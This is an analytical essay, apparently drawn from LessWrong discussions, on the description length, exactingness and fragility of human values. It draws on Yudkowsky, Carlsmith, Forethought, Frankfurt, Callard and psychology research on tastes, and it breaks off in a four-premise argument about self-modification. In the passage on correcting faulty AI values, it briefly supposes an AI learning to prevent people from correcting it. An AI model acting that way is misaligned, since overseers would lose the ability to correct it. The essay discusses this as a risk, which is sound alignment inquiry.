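Nayebi calculates that one method of reaching agreement could take agents with limited computing power a number of steps about 19 trillion digits long, even with only two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances. Like Zarncke's 20 billion demonstrations, that figure is an upper bound on what the method needs, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long.

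Rare disagreements about values take many cases to find, however short the description of those values is. Suppose an AI and its overseer disagree only about a situation that comes up once in a million cases. If they compare their judgements on cases drawn at random, they should expect to need about a million to find the disagreement. Nayebi therefore recommends that developers look for the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous instead of trying to test an AI evenly across everything it might do.

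## Short descriptions and exacting demands

Someone who wants every tile on a million-tile floor to be white can say so in a few words. But a builder who picked black and white tiles at random would almost certainly never lay such a floor. So even if human values have a short description, they might still be very hard to satisfy.

### Measuring how exacting a preference is

A preference is exacting if only a small share of the possible outcomes would satisfy it. If S is the set of outcomes that would, and μ(S) is their share of all possible outcomes, then

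exactingness = −log<sub>2</sub> μ(S).

If half of all outcomes would do, the exactingness is 1 bit, and every further bit halves the share.

Suppose the possible outcomes are all the strings of 1,000 bits, and each counts equally. Only one of these 2<sup>1000</sup> strings is all zeros, so a preference for that string has an exactingness of 1,000 bits, although its description is very short. Now suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, records the result as a string r, and will accept any string except r. Nearly every string satisfies this preference, so its exactingness is practically zero. But stating it takes about 1,000 bits, because the statement has to identify r, however it is worded. Anyone with a program that recognised the acceptable strings could find r by trying every string until the program rejected one, so the program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of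 r.

| Preference | Description length | Exactingness |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Very short | 1,000 bits |
| Only the random string r | About 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Any string that starts with a zero | Very short | 1 bit |
| Any string except r | About 1,000 bits | Almost 0 |

Yudkowsky proposed a closely related measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It takes the share of all outcomes that an agent would rank at least as high as the one it achieved, and converts that share to bits in the same way. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes has exerted 2 bits of optimisation power, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good. The exactingness of a preference is the least optimisation power needed to satisfy it.

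Both measures depend on which outcomes count as possible and how likely each one is. *How to measure optimisation power* gives a one-in-a-million result 19.9 bits, but raises the question of what would count as a million random tries. The answer can change the figure enormously. Hardly any random arrangement of the atoms in a kitchen contains a cup of tea, but tea is quite likely if somebody is at home at four in the afternoon. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which can describe what would happen if the agent did nothing. Asking how exacting a person's values are makes sense only once such a distribution is chosen.

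How exacting a preference is also depends on what counts as satisfying it. People usually like some outcomes more than others without drawing a line between success and failure, so someone has to choose where to draw it. A preference is less exacting if the line is at 50 per cent of the best possible value than if it is at 90 per cent.

Yudkowsky's discussion also suggests a physical limit on how exacting a preference can be and still be satisfied. He imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world survives. Whoever sets it to the right position removes one bit of disorder from the switch. By the second law of thermodynamics, they must add at least as much disorder somewhere else, perhaps as a little waste heat. Nobody cares about the heat. But a person who cared just as much about the exact state of every particle would have nowhere to put the disorder. People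 are very far from this limit, and they could still have preferences that physics makes impossible to satisfy.

### The Mandelbrot set

TristanTrim used the Mandelbrot set, a set of points in the plane, to illustrate how values with a short description can still be demanding. Each point is treated as a complex number c. Starting from zero, one repeatedly squares the current number and adds c, and the point belongs to the set if the results stay within some limit. For c = −1, they alternate between −1 and 0, so the point belongs. For c = 1, they run 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing, so it doesn't. This one-line rule produces a boundary with new detail at every scale. TristanTrim suggested that if human values were like this, their description could be very short and they would still place "very exacting constraints on the universe".

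A region with an intricate boundary can still be large. The Mandelbrot set has an area of about 1.5, which is about 9 per cent of a 4-by-4 square containing it, so a wish for any point in the set has an exactingness of only about 3.4 bits within that square. Someone with that wish could also stay well away from the boundary by choosing a point near zero, since every point within 0.25 of zero belongs to the set.

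A wish for a correct picture of the set is far more exacting. A black-and-white picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is one of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible pictures, so wanting every pixel right has an exactingness of a million bits. A program of a few lines can draw it by repeating a calculation up to a fixed number of times for each pixel. Doubling the resolution in both directions raises the exactingness to four million bits and hardly lengthens the program. Human values could therefore be extremely exacting even if their description length were limited.

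Q Home replied that the principle about comprehensible values uses a different measure of simplicity, and TristanTrim didn't see how that changed things. It does make a difference, because Q Home's ranking favours things that behave smoothly and have few separate parts. The boundary of the Mandelbrot set isn't smooth, so the principle predicts that people won't care about getting it right at every scale, even though the rule that generates it is short. This is a fair answer as an account of what people care about now.

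However, comprehensible wishes can be exacting too. If each tile could equally well have been black, the white floor has an exactingness of a million bits, yet anyone can see at a glance what its owner wants. Q Home's ranking concerns which things people care about, whereas exactingness depends on how many states of those things they would accept. The ranking somewhat limits how precise a single wish can be. For example, hardly anyone would care about a ball's position to the nearest nanometre, because nobody could notice so small a difference. But the ranking doesn't obviously limit how many noticeable things a person might want to be exactly right.

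### Complex values and complex outcomes

Wei Dai argued in and around the post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* that complex values do not necessarily lead to complex outcomes, or simple values to simple ones.

A judge of 1,000-bit strings could have extremely complex values and a simple ideal. Suppose the judge scores the strings from a table of random marks but always gives the top mark to the string of zeros. The table has 2<sup>1000</sup> entries, so nobody could describe the judge's taste briefly, but the judge's favorite string is easy to describe. Similarly, a person with many complicated tastes might be happiest on an empty beach.

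The opposite case caused more argument among readers of the post. One reader pointed out that the wish to win at go is simple but has led people to write very elaborate programs. An agent that wanted only to fill the universe with pleasure would likewise need spacecraft, fusion power and much else. Others answered that this confuses what is hard to do with what takes a lot of information to specify. Given unlimited time, a short program could check every possible outcome and print the best one. In symbols,

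K(x*) ≤ K(U) + K(Ω) + c,

where U is the utility function, Ω is the set of possible outcomes, x* is the best of them, and c is a constant that covers the search instructions. If the utility function and the set of possibilities both have short descriptions, so does at least one ideal outcome.

This argument is correct, but it applies to only one of the outcomes that might satisfy a preference. For example, a preference for 1,000-bit strings that start with a zero is very simple, but most of the strings that satisfy it take nearly 1,000 bits to describe. A real agent also can't check every possibility, so it will settle for an outcome it manages to find, which may contain a lot of accidental detail. A civilisation's cities and machines are therefore poor evidence of how complex its values are.

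### What a small mistake costs

Fragility is how much value people lose if a powerful agent pursues a slightly wrong specification of their values. It is separate from both description length and exactingness.

Two people could both like a string of 1,000 zeros best among all strings of 1,000 binary digits. Alice thinks that every other string is worthless, while Bob thinks that each zero contributes a thousandth of the total value. Both preferences have short descriptions, and only the string of zeros gives either person full value. But if a mistake in the specification changes one zero to a one, Alice loses all of that value and Bob loses 0.1 per cent of it.

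In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human values are more like Alice's than Bob's. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits human morals in detail. The system must also inherit what he calls metamorals, the standards people use to judge whether a change in their morals is an improvement.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values but no desire to avoid repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might pursue the right feelings without caring whether they reflected anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. In a third example, an agent that doesn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits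 that he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that most possible agents would explore only as long as it was useful, then keep repeating the best option they had found. He is replying to some readers who expect a very intelligent mind to notice that endless repetition is pointless, or who think boredom must be universal because exploration is useful. A mind without boredom would see nothing wrong with the repetition and would have no reason to acquire the missing value.

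He accepts that a good future may look unfamiliar, and says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share. But he thinks such a future is unlikely to come about unless somebody values it, and a mind that cares only about paperclips wouldn't value it.

He also says that only some single mistakes would destroy all value, a more modest claim than the common reading of the essay, that any small error would be ruinous. The LessWrong wiki's entry on complexity of value illustrates the stronger claim with a phone call, in which dialling nine of ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90 per cent like your friend. But a letter with a small mistake in the house number may still reach a neighbour who passes it on. Which comparison suits human values better depends on how the parts of those values combine.

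The simplest possibilities are that total value is the average of its components or their product, with each component scored from 0 to 1:

| Components | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, each 90 per cent right | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| One hundred, each 90 per cent right | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| Ten, one missing and the rest perfect | 0.9 | 0 |
| One hundred, one missing and the rest perfect | 0.99 | 0 |

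If value is the product of its components, keeping 90 per cent of it requires each component to be about 99 per cent right when there are ten, and about 99.9 per cent right when there are a hundred. If value is their average, it is enough for each to be 90 per cent right, however many there are.

Sensitivity to many small errors also differs from sensitivity to one omission. Suppose value is the geometric mean of n components (the nth root of their product). If every component is 90 per cent right, value is 0.9 whether there are ten components or a hundred, but it is zero if any component is missing. Yudkowsky's examples support the geometric mean at least as well as they support the simple product, because each leaves out something entirely.

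Neither rule seems right for everything people value. A universe without conscious experience may well be worthless however many discoveries its machines make, so consciousness looks like a factor in a product. A life without friends lacks something important, but most people wouldn't call it worthless if it contained love, knowledge and interesting work, so friendship doesn't look like such a factor. If only a few components are essential in the way consciousness seems to be, developers have to make sure to include those few, and moderate errors elsewhere may lose only a moderate amount of value.

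### Learned descriptions and hard optimisation

In discussing fragility in *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that Yudkowsky's examples involve very specific ways of being slightly wrong. These mistakes resemble forgetting to mention nostrils when defining a face in words. A machine that has learned from thousands of photographs might get the shape of a nostril a little wrong, but it is unlikely to produce faces without nostrils. Similarly, an AI that learned about human flourishing from many examples might have a slightly distorted idea of it without leaving out consciousness or variety.

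Even a hand-written description could be better than the thought experiments suggest. People who devise these experiments typically spend an hour or so imagining how a careless programmer might go wrong. A hundred people who spent a hundred years on the description and checked carefully for omissions might get quite close. These are good reasons to doubt that a realistic specification would lack a whole component of value.

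A short learned description of human values is less reassuring if a powerful agent searches for the outcomes that score highest on it. An image classifier that recognises ordinary photographs of faces very well may give an even higher score to a pattern that looks like static to people. Such mistakes hardly matter when the classifier is sorting photographs, but someone who searches all possible images for the highest score may find one.

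Carlsmith calls this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it). Suppose a music school judges pianists by how many correct notes they play per minute. Among its students, faster players may well be better musicians. But the recording with the most notes per minute, out of all possible recordings, would probably be a meaningless blur. Searching a much larger set of options can break the connection between the measure and what people care about. If it breaks completely, the top-scoring outcome should be about as good as one picked at random.

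In that case, the damage depends on how exacting the preference is. A random outcome satisfies a preference of E bits with probability 2<sup>−E</sup>. A random string would therefore almost certainly disappoint someone who wants 1,000 zeros and satisfy someone who will accept any string except r.

Carlsmith doesn't regard the argument as conclusive, because it needs an account of when and why optimising for one set of values stops satisfying another. For example, if a person wants at least one public garden in their city and an agent wants as many as possible, the person gets what they want however hard the agent optimises. The argument is more convincing when the person's values are exacting and the agent can benefit by moving far from the cases where their values agree.

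### Differences between people

If small differences in values become disastrous under extreme optimisation, people should worry about each other's values too. Carlsmith points out that the extremal Goodhart argument does not limit which differences in values it covers. Some of his friends accept moral views that would allow endless repetition of the best experience, or happy lives in an experience machine. On Yudkowsky's account, putting one of these friends in charge of the future might destroy nearly all value.

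Moral theories that agree in everyday life can also disagree enormously about extreme cases. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who notes that charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong under nearly every moral system, because people developed these systems to fit the same familiar cases. Taken to extremes, one system might imply that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, and another that we should spend eternity singing praises to God. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, may be very similar people, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians might aim for a universe full of bliss and the negative utilitarians for an empty one.

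Carlsmith extends this reasoning to a person's own future self. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might change someone's values slightly. If even the smallest difference in values were fatal, people could trust no one with the future except themselves at this exact moment. The reasoning would apply even more strongly to people who deliberately modified their own minds.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks that a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. One possible explanation is that people's values would become similar if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has adequately defended. Another is that the extremal Goodhart argument is overstated, in which case the danger from some AI systems may be overstated too. But people differ less from each other than from most possible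 AIs, so evidence that humans could trust each other wouldn't by itself show that they could trust an AI.

He also suggests that much of the apparent danger comes from imagining a single agent with unlimited power. People have never had identical values, and they can live together partly because laws, rivals and shared customs stop anyone from imposing their ideal world on everyone else. An AI with somewhat wrong values might do limited harm under similar constraints. But if AIs indifferent to human welfare held nearly all the power, having several of them would not help people much.

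One commenter on the essay made a related point about population growth. Each new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few people think they would be better off if the world had 800 million people instead of eight billion. This is a good objection to the claim that adding agents with different values always makes things worse. It doesn't directly test the fragility argument, because population growth doesn't give anyone complete control.

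The harm from an AI's faulty values also depends on how quickly people correct them compared with how quickly the harm grows. Yudkowsky's examples assume that a mind keeps its faulty values for ever, but in practice developers might notice problems and replace a system before it had much control. Suppose AI's growing influence would increase the harm by 20 per cent a year, but people then removed 30 per cent of the total each year. The harm would fall by 16 per cent a year. If they removed only 10 per cent, it would grow by 8 per cent a year. Nobody knows the real rates, and they could change suddenly if an AI learned to prevent people from correcting it.

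### How narrow the target is

Researchers at Forethought, which studies how to navigate the transition to advanced AI, have tried to estimate how easily the future could miss most of its potential value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, and near-best if it has at least 90 per cent.

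They then ask how likely a mostly-great future would be if humanity survived but people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. A moral view is fussy if this probability is very low, for example below 1 per cent. The probability is a measure of exactingness, with the likely futures as the set of outcomes, and 1 per cent corresponds to about 6.6 bits.

To show how a future could do well in many ways and still fall far short, they treat its value as the product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score per factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the product is only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. About 1.5 per cent of futures score at least half of that, so reaching that level has an exactingness of about 6 bits. This is far less than the million bits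 for a white floor because the two figures use very different sets of possible outcomes.

The model assumes that value is a product, so the case for fragility depends on whether real moral views work this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live freely, without war or environmental destruction. Its inhabitants could still be making a serious moral mistake without noticing, such as exploiting digital minds or misunderstanding what makes a life go well. A society devoted to friendship and achievement might waste most of its resources if pleasure is all that matters. But if friendship and achievement matter in themselves, a universe of machines that feel only bliss might miss nearly everything of value.

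If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, a near-best future has to use almost all the resources within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. If some uses of resources are many times better than others, people would also have to use them in almost exactly the best way.

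A view that limits how much good humanity can add might avoid this, but it can also be fussy if it counts good and bad things separately. Suppose one solar system of happy people achieves more than half of the greatest possible good, and bad things count in the same way. One solar system of misery would then do more than half of the greatest possible harm, even if billions of galaxies were flourishing. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit makes the view more easygoing, but this has another odd result. If a million galaxies of good things exactly balanced a million galaxies of bad things, adding one happy solar system could make the future mostly great.

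These arguments show that it is hard to state a consistent and easygoing view about very large futures, but not that a future with a small fraction of the best possible value would be bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by comparing gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50 per cent chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is preferable to the certainty of the other. If they are right that most futures fall far short of the best, people should prefer a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Many people would refuse that gamble. On this definition, their refusal is evidence that their values are less fussy than Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, though they could reply that people are bad at imagining how good the best futures would be.

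They also reach a different conclusion from Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI with slightly wrong values would probably create a dull and nearly worthless future. They argue that even a future people would love to live in may be much worse than the best one. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) writes that if humanity survives this century, he expects the future to be, on average, less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible ones. A future 5 per cent as good as those could still be far better than the present.

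Hitting a narrow target is unlikely only if nobody aims at it well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers design them to fly. MacAskill nevertheless thinks future people are unlikely to aim well enough to reach a near-best future. They would need to know roughly what the best outcomes are and want to bring them about. An exacting preference is much easier to aim at if its description is short enough to pass on. For example, the builder who knows that the owner wants a white floor can order a million white tiles.

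## How people already choose and refine their own preferences

People acquire exacting preferences about things like opera or wine over years, and some set out to do so. Philosophers have long studied how someone can choose what to want, and psychologists have measured some of the results. This research helps us understand why anyone would choose to become harder to please, and whether learning to notice more usually has that effect, though none of it concerns people who could redesign their minds at will.

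### Wanting to want something

In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of preferences about preferences. A smoker's desire for a cigarette is a first-order desire, and her wish to be rid of that desire is a second-order desire. Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that Frankfurt uses "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads to action.

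MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* illustrates the account with two drug addicts. One craves the drug and takes it, despite wanting not to crave it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting desires about the drug but doesn't care which one prevails. Frankfurt thinks that only the first addict is a person in the full sense, a claim the course notes call "a bit stipulative".

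Frankfurt also imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them better. The doctor has no wish to take the drug and doesn't want the craving to lead to action. So people can want to have a desire without wanting to satisfy it.

### Working towards a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, separates two kinds of deliberate change. One is self-cultivation, in which people change a desire or habit to serve a value they already hold. Callard was a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, who put meat in everything they cooked for her. She valued being a good guest and thought a good guest enjoys what her hosts offer, so she set out to enjoy meat, knowing from the start what she would gain.

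Aspiring means trying to acquire a new value for its own sake. Callard began a doctorate in classics although she could say only vaguely what was good about a classicist's life. She struggled through thousands of pages of translation and learned Italian so she could go to Rome to speak Latin. The value of the work gradually became clearer to her.

This account relies on the difference between believing that something is valuable and valuing it. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but people who know her would be baffled if she travelled to Germany to hear it. Someone who values opera also responds to it emotionally, treats it as a reason to act, and feels that these responses are justified.

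Some philosophers doubt that acquiring a new value can be rational. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that when a person decides whether to emigrate or whether to have a child, their present and future selves have different reasons, so favouring either set is arbitrary. L. A. Paul suggested that a general preference for having new preferences might justify the choice. Callard replies that this preference would be as much a reason to emigrate as to have a child, so it can't explain why someone chooses one over the other.

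Callard argues in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) that aspirants act on an incomplete grasp of a value. They can tell that they don't yet appreciate it properly, and they feel a need to do better. The change is usually gradual. Thomason notes in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same title, that people who decide to become parents have often imagined parenthood and watched other people's children beforehand.

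*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a more critical review, objects that Callard's aspirants have only intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. Many real learners do have that desire. Someone who takes a course on classical music probably enjoys a few pieces already and wants to find out what she is missing in the rest.

### Whether preferring a preference is having it

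In the comments on Q Home's post, TristanTrim imagined a person using their present preferences to rate every set of preferences they might have in future, then improving their mind in whatever direction led to the highest-rated set. TristanTrim also had an intuition that preferring a future preference is "synonymous" with already having it. If so, people who modified themselves would only be working out in detail what they already wanted.

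The suggestion works well when someone wants a new preference purely for its results. For example, a man might wish he preferred fruit to cake because he wants to be healthy. He rates the possible preferences by how healthy they would make him, so his rating already includes a preference for health. A friend who planned the man's meals for his health would choose the same food whether or not the man had learned to like fruit.

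But he still likes cake better, so he hasn't acquired the preference he wants. Callard was in the same position when she wanted to enjoy meat but didn't yet. Frankfurt's doctor is a clearer exception, because the doctor wants to crave the drug but doesn't want to take it.

Aspiration is even harder to reconcile with the suggestion. A woman who wants to love opera may not care which of two performances she hears, and may not even be able to hear the difference, while an opera lover might pay a lot for one and leave the other at the interval. If wanting to love opera were the same preference as loving it, the beginner would already care about the difference.

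TristanTrim could reply that she does have a preference, for whichever performance she would prefer after ten years of listening. That wish refers to her future taste without describing it, just as an instruction to obey the law refers to thousands of pages of statutes. TristanTrim allowed that the two kinds of preference differ in "uncompressed specification size". The wish is short, but the taste might take a long time to describe because much of its information will come from teachers, recordings and chance.

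But more than one taste may satisfy her wish. After ten years of study, she might be devoted to Wagner or unable to bear him, depending on her teacher. If she would endorse either result, her present preferences don't determine which one she will have. At most, she already has the part of her future preference that both results share.

The distinction also matters to anyone who wants to help her. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, describes a person who would prefer poetry to cheap thrills if he could change his preferences without difficulty or sacrifice, but whose taste for cheap thrills is fixed. A friend who wants only to do him good should probably give him cheap wine for his birthday rather than a volume of Shelley, because the present should suit the tastes he has now.

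### Whether people's values really change

If a future preference isn't already present, acquiring it is a real change in what the person values. In *1. Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that such changes are common and take several forms. A new value can add to a person's existing values or replace one of them, as when someone stops eating meat because her view of animals has changed. A person can also refine a value. Clara, for example, used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks that it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

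Suppose that 80 of the 100 things Clara might say in a conversation are true, but only 50 are also free of deception. Then ruling out deception as well as falsehood has raised the exactingness of her standard from 0.32 bits to 1 bit. If she had instead decided to accept kind white lies, and that had raised the number of permissible remarks from 80 to 90, the exactingness would have fallen to 0.15 bits. Either refinement could make her idea of honesty take longer to describe, so a more detailed value isn't necessarily harder to satisfy.

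Ammann's main argument starts from the limits of human minds. Nobody is born with a picture of every situation they might face, so people meet new situations about which they have no view, and they have to change their values to form one. Ammann's examples include modern contraception, which raised new questions about sex, marriage and the role of women, and artificial wombs, which might do the same for parenthood.

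Ammann uses the example of a child who hates violence to answer the objection that people merely discover values they had all along. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might conclude that a strong state with a monopoly on force prevents the most violence. If either could happen, depending on what the child experiences, then the child did not already hold the adult's view. Claiming otherwise would also not have helped anyone predict which view the child would adopt.

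Another objection is that only superficial values change, and that they change to serve deeper ones. Someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolates will lose interest when she learns it is empty, but she still likes chocolate. Similarly, a man who learns to love poetry may have found a new source of the pleasure he always wanted. Ammann answers that one can invent a deeper value to explain any change, and that a value as abstract as pleasure doesn't help predict whether the man will take up poetry or jazz.

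These replies are convincing about many ordinary cases, but the argument from new situations proves less than Ammann claims. A fixed rule can cover things a person has never imagined. Someone who judges food only by its taste, for example, can judge a newly discovered fruit without changing any values. New situations force a change only when a person's existing values don't determine the answer. That probably happens often, since few people have rules this complete, but how often depends on the person and can't be inferred from the fact that human minds are limited.

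### Why anyone would want an expensive taste

Political philosophers have argued about people who deliberately make themselves harder to please. They use the example of Louis, a character Ronald Dworkin invented in 1981. Louis lives in a society that gives people whatever resources they need to have equal welfare, meaning that they all enjoy their lives, or get what they want, to the same degree. He sets out to acquire an expensive taste. If he succeeds, his old income will satisfy him less, and society will have to give him more money at other people's expense. Dworkin thought this unfair, and concluded that a just society should equalise resources rather than welfare.

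In 1982, John Rawls used a similar case, in which one person is content with milk, bread and beans and another is distraught without fine wines and exotic dishes. He thought people could reasonably be expected to bear the cost of tastes they had helped to form.

Arneson and G. A. Cohen agreed that Louis has no claim to extra money, but they denied that this counts against measuring how well off people are by their welfare. Arneson proposed that people should have equal opportunities for welfare. On this view, Louis has no claim because he had the same opportunities as everyone else and used some of his to acquire a costly taste. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), Cohen argued that egalitarians should compensate people for bad luck but not for their choices. Some people need thick sweaters and a lot of fuel to feel as warm as others do. In Dworkin's terms they have an expensive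 taste, but they didn't choose it, so Cohen thought they should get help.

Cohen later allowed that even some chosen tastes deserve compensation. According to *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009), he came to distinguish tastes based on a judgement about what is valuable from mere likings. People who judge that some kind of music is better than the rest can't reasonably be expected to avoid growing to love it just because tickets are expensive.

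Much of this debate takes Louis's motives for granted. In *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, Kaplow (2006) asks why anyone would choose such a taste. People on a fixed income have a reason to acquire cheap tastes, which would give them more satisfaction for the same money. Cohen likewise notes that people can satisfy more of their preferences by cultivating ones that are easier to satisfy. Even Louis doesn't gain, because the extra money only brings him back to everyone else's level of welfare.

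If Louis knows all this, he must want something besides a higher score on his society's measure of welfare. Dworkin mentions that people sometimes pick up tastes carelessly, on a whim or even perversely, but asks readers to suppose that Louis is trying to make his life better in some way. He may think the things he is learning to love are more worth loving. Arneson allows for this motive. If a Buddhist converts to Hinduism and rightly thinks her new values are better founded, Arneson would not say that her welfare must have fallen just because those values are harder to live up to.

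A refined taste may also allow more enjoyment. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel interpret John Stuart Mill's claim that some pleasures are higher than others in this way. For them, a cultivated preference is superior because it lets a person get more pleasure. Whether such a taste is a burden then depends on how much pleasure it brings for its cost. In Kaplow's example, one person likes a good that costs $5 and another likes a good that costs $10. If the more expensive good gives twice the benefit, the two people will be equally well off on the same income.

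A listener who trains her ear may face a similar trade-off. Imagine that every recording used to give her 6 points of enjoyment out of 10. After training, ordinary recordings give her 4 and excellent ones give her 9. She gains overall if more than 40 per cent of what she hears is excellent, and loses if less is. People therefore have more reason to acquire a new taste if they expect to be able to satisfy it. In this example, becoming harder to please is an unwanted side effect of learning to enjoy excellent recordings more.

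### The case for wanting less

Several ancient traditions advise people to change their desires in the opposite direction. Epicurus taught that plain food gives as much pleasure as a luxurious meal once it has removed the pain of hunger. He regarded desires for things like unlimited wealth as empty because nothing could satisfy them. He didn't object to luxuries that came along by chance, and thought people used to simple food would enjoy them more.

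The Stoic philosopher Epictetus told his students to wish for events to happen as they do. If a person managed this completely, every outcome in the world would satisfy them, so their preferences about the world would not be exacting at all. But the Stoics still had exacting preferences about their own character. They held that virtue is the only real good, and their standard of virtue was so high that they doubted whether anyone had ever met it.

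Buddhist teaching traces suffering to craving and offers a way to end craving. Many Buddhist teachers train students to notice sensations in fine detail and let them pass. If this training works as intended, people come to demand less even as they notice more, so learning to perceive more finely doesn't have to raise a person's standards.

Wanting less can also be a form of self-deception. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has shrunk in this way to fit what is available, without the person noticing or controlling the change. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires, as the Stoics recommended. Character planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have rather than lower their opinion of what they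 can't, as the fox does.

It can be hard to tell the two apart from the outside. A poor woman who says she is content may have thought carefully about what matters to her, or she may have stopped hoping for things she was never offered. Her contentment alone doesn't show that her preferences are good. Elster also points out that some people want things precisely because they can't have them. They would keep wanting things out of reach, however much they got.

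### Trained palates, high standards and rising aspirations

Wine is a convenient way to test whether people who notice more also demand more, because researchers can hide the label. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings of wines that cost between $1.65 and $150. Untrained drinkers liked the expensive wines slightly less. On a 100-point scale, their model predicts that untrained drinkers would rate a wine about four points lower than one that cost a tenth as much, while drinkers with some training would rate it about seven points higher.

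The estimate for trained drinkers is less certain because few of them took part. The study also compared different people at one time, and those who already preferred expensive wine may have been more likely to take a course. It suggests only that trained drinkers prefer somewhat different wines, and doesn't show that training spoiled anyone's enjoyment of cheap wine, which is what would make them harder to please.

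Experts' ability to detect differences also has limits. Robert Hodgson (2008) tested between 65 and 70 judges a year at a large Californian wine competition by secretly giving them the same wine three times, poured from one bottle. Only about 10 per cent of the judges gave it scores within a single medal range. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. At least in wine, experts may sometimes demand differences they can't reliably detect.

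Other psychologists have studied high standards directly. Barry Schwartz and colleagues (2002) devised a questionnaire to separate maximisers, who look for the best option, from satisficers, who take the first one that is good enough. In seven groups of people, those who scored higher for maximising tended to be less happy and feel more regret. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed university students looking for their first jobs. The maximisers found jobs with starting salaries about 20 per cent higher (roughly $44,500 against $37,100) but were less satisfied with those jobs.

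This seems to show that demanding people do better and feel worse, but the result depends on how researchers measure maximising. The original questionnaire also asks about difficulty making decisions and constantly checking for alternatives, which could make people unhappy whatever their standards. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) wrote a new questionnaire that focused on the aim of getting the best, and found no relation between its scores and life satisfaction. High standards may therefore do little harm if a person can stop searching.

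A famous experiment on the burden of choice has also held up poorly. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a display of jams in a shop. When it offered 6 jams, 30 per cent of the people who stopped bought one, compared with 3 per cent when it offered 24. But when Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments on having more options, the average effect was close to zero, although results varied widely. A later review by Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) found that large selections cause more trouble for people who are unsure what they want, so a person with well-developed taste might find it easier to choose among many jams than a beginner.

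Standards can rise without training, because people get used to having more. Alois Stutzer (2004) found in Swiss survey data that people's income aspirations rose with their own income and with the average income where they lived. Among people with the same income, those with higher aspirations were less satisfied with their lives.

Studies of lottery winners offer evidence on whether rising aspirations cancel out the benefits of having more. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) reported that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than 22 people who hadn't won, and took less pleasure in everyday activities such as eating breakfast or talking to a friend. The sample was small, and the researchers interviewed the winners only after they had won. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners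 of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference didn't shrink over time, although the effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller. If the winners' aspirations rose, they didn't rise enough to cancel out the gain in life satisfaction.

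## Whether repeated self-modification would make preferences more exacting

TristanTrim asks about people who could alter their own minds, use their altered minds to plan the next alteration, and repeat this for as long as they liked. Wine students and lottery winners, by contrast, changed only what they knew or owned.

### The argument step by step

TristanTrim sketched the argument in a few sentences under Q Home's post. It seems to need four premises:

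1. People are dissatisfied with what their minds can do, and would improve them if they could.
2. A better mind can hold more articulate preferences, meaning preferences that draw finer distinctions.
3. People's present preferences also rate the preferences they might have next, and they approve of some that are more articulate.
4. Each improved person is in the same position as before, and nothing stops the process.

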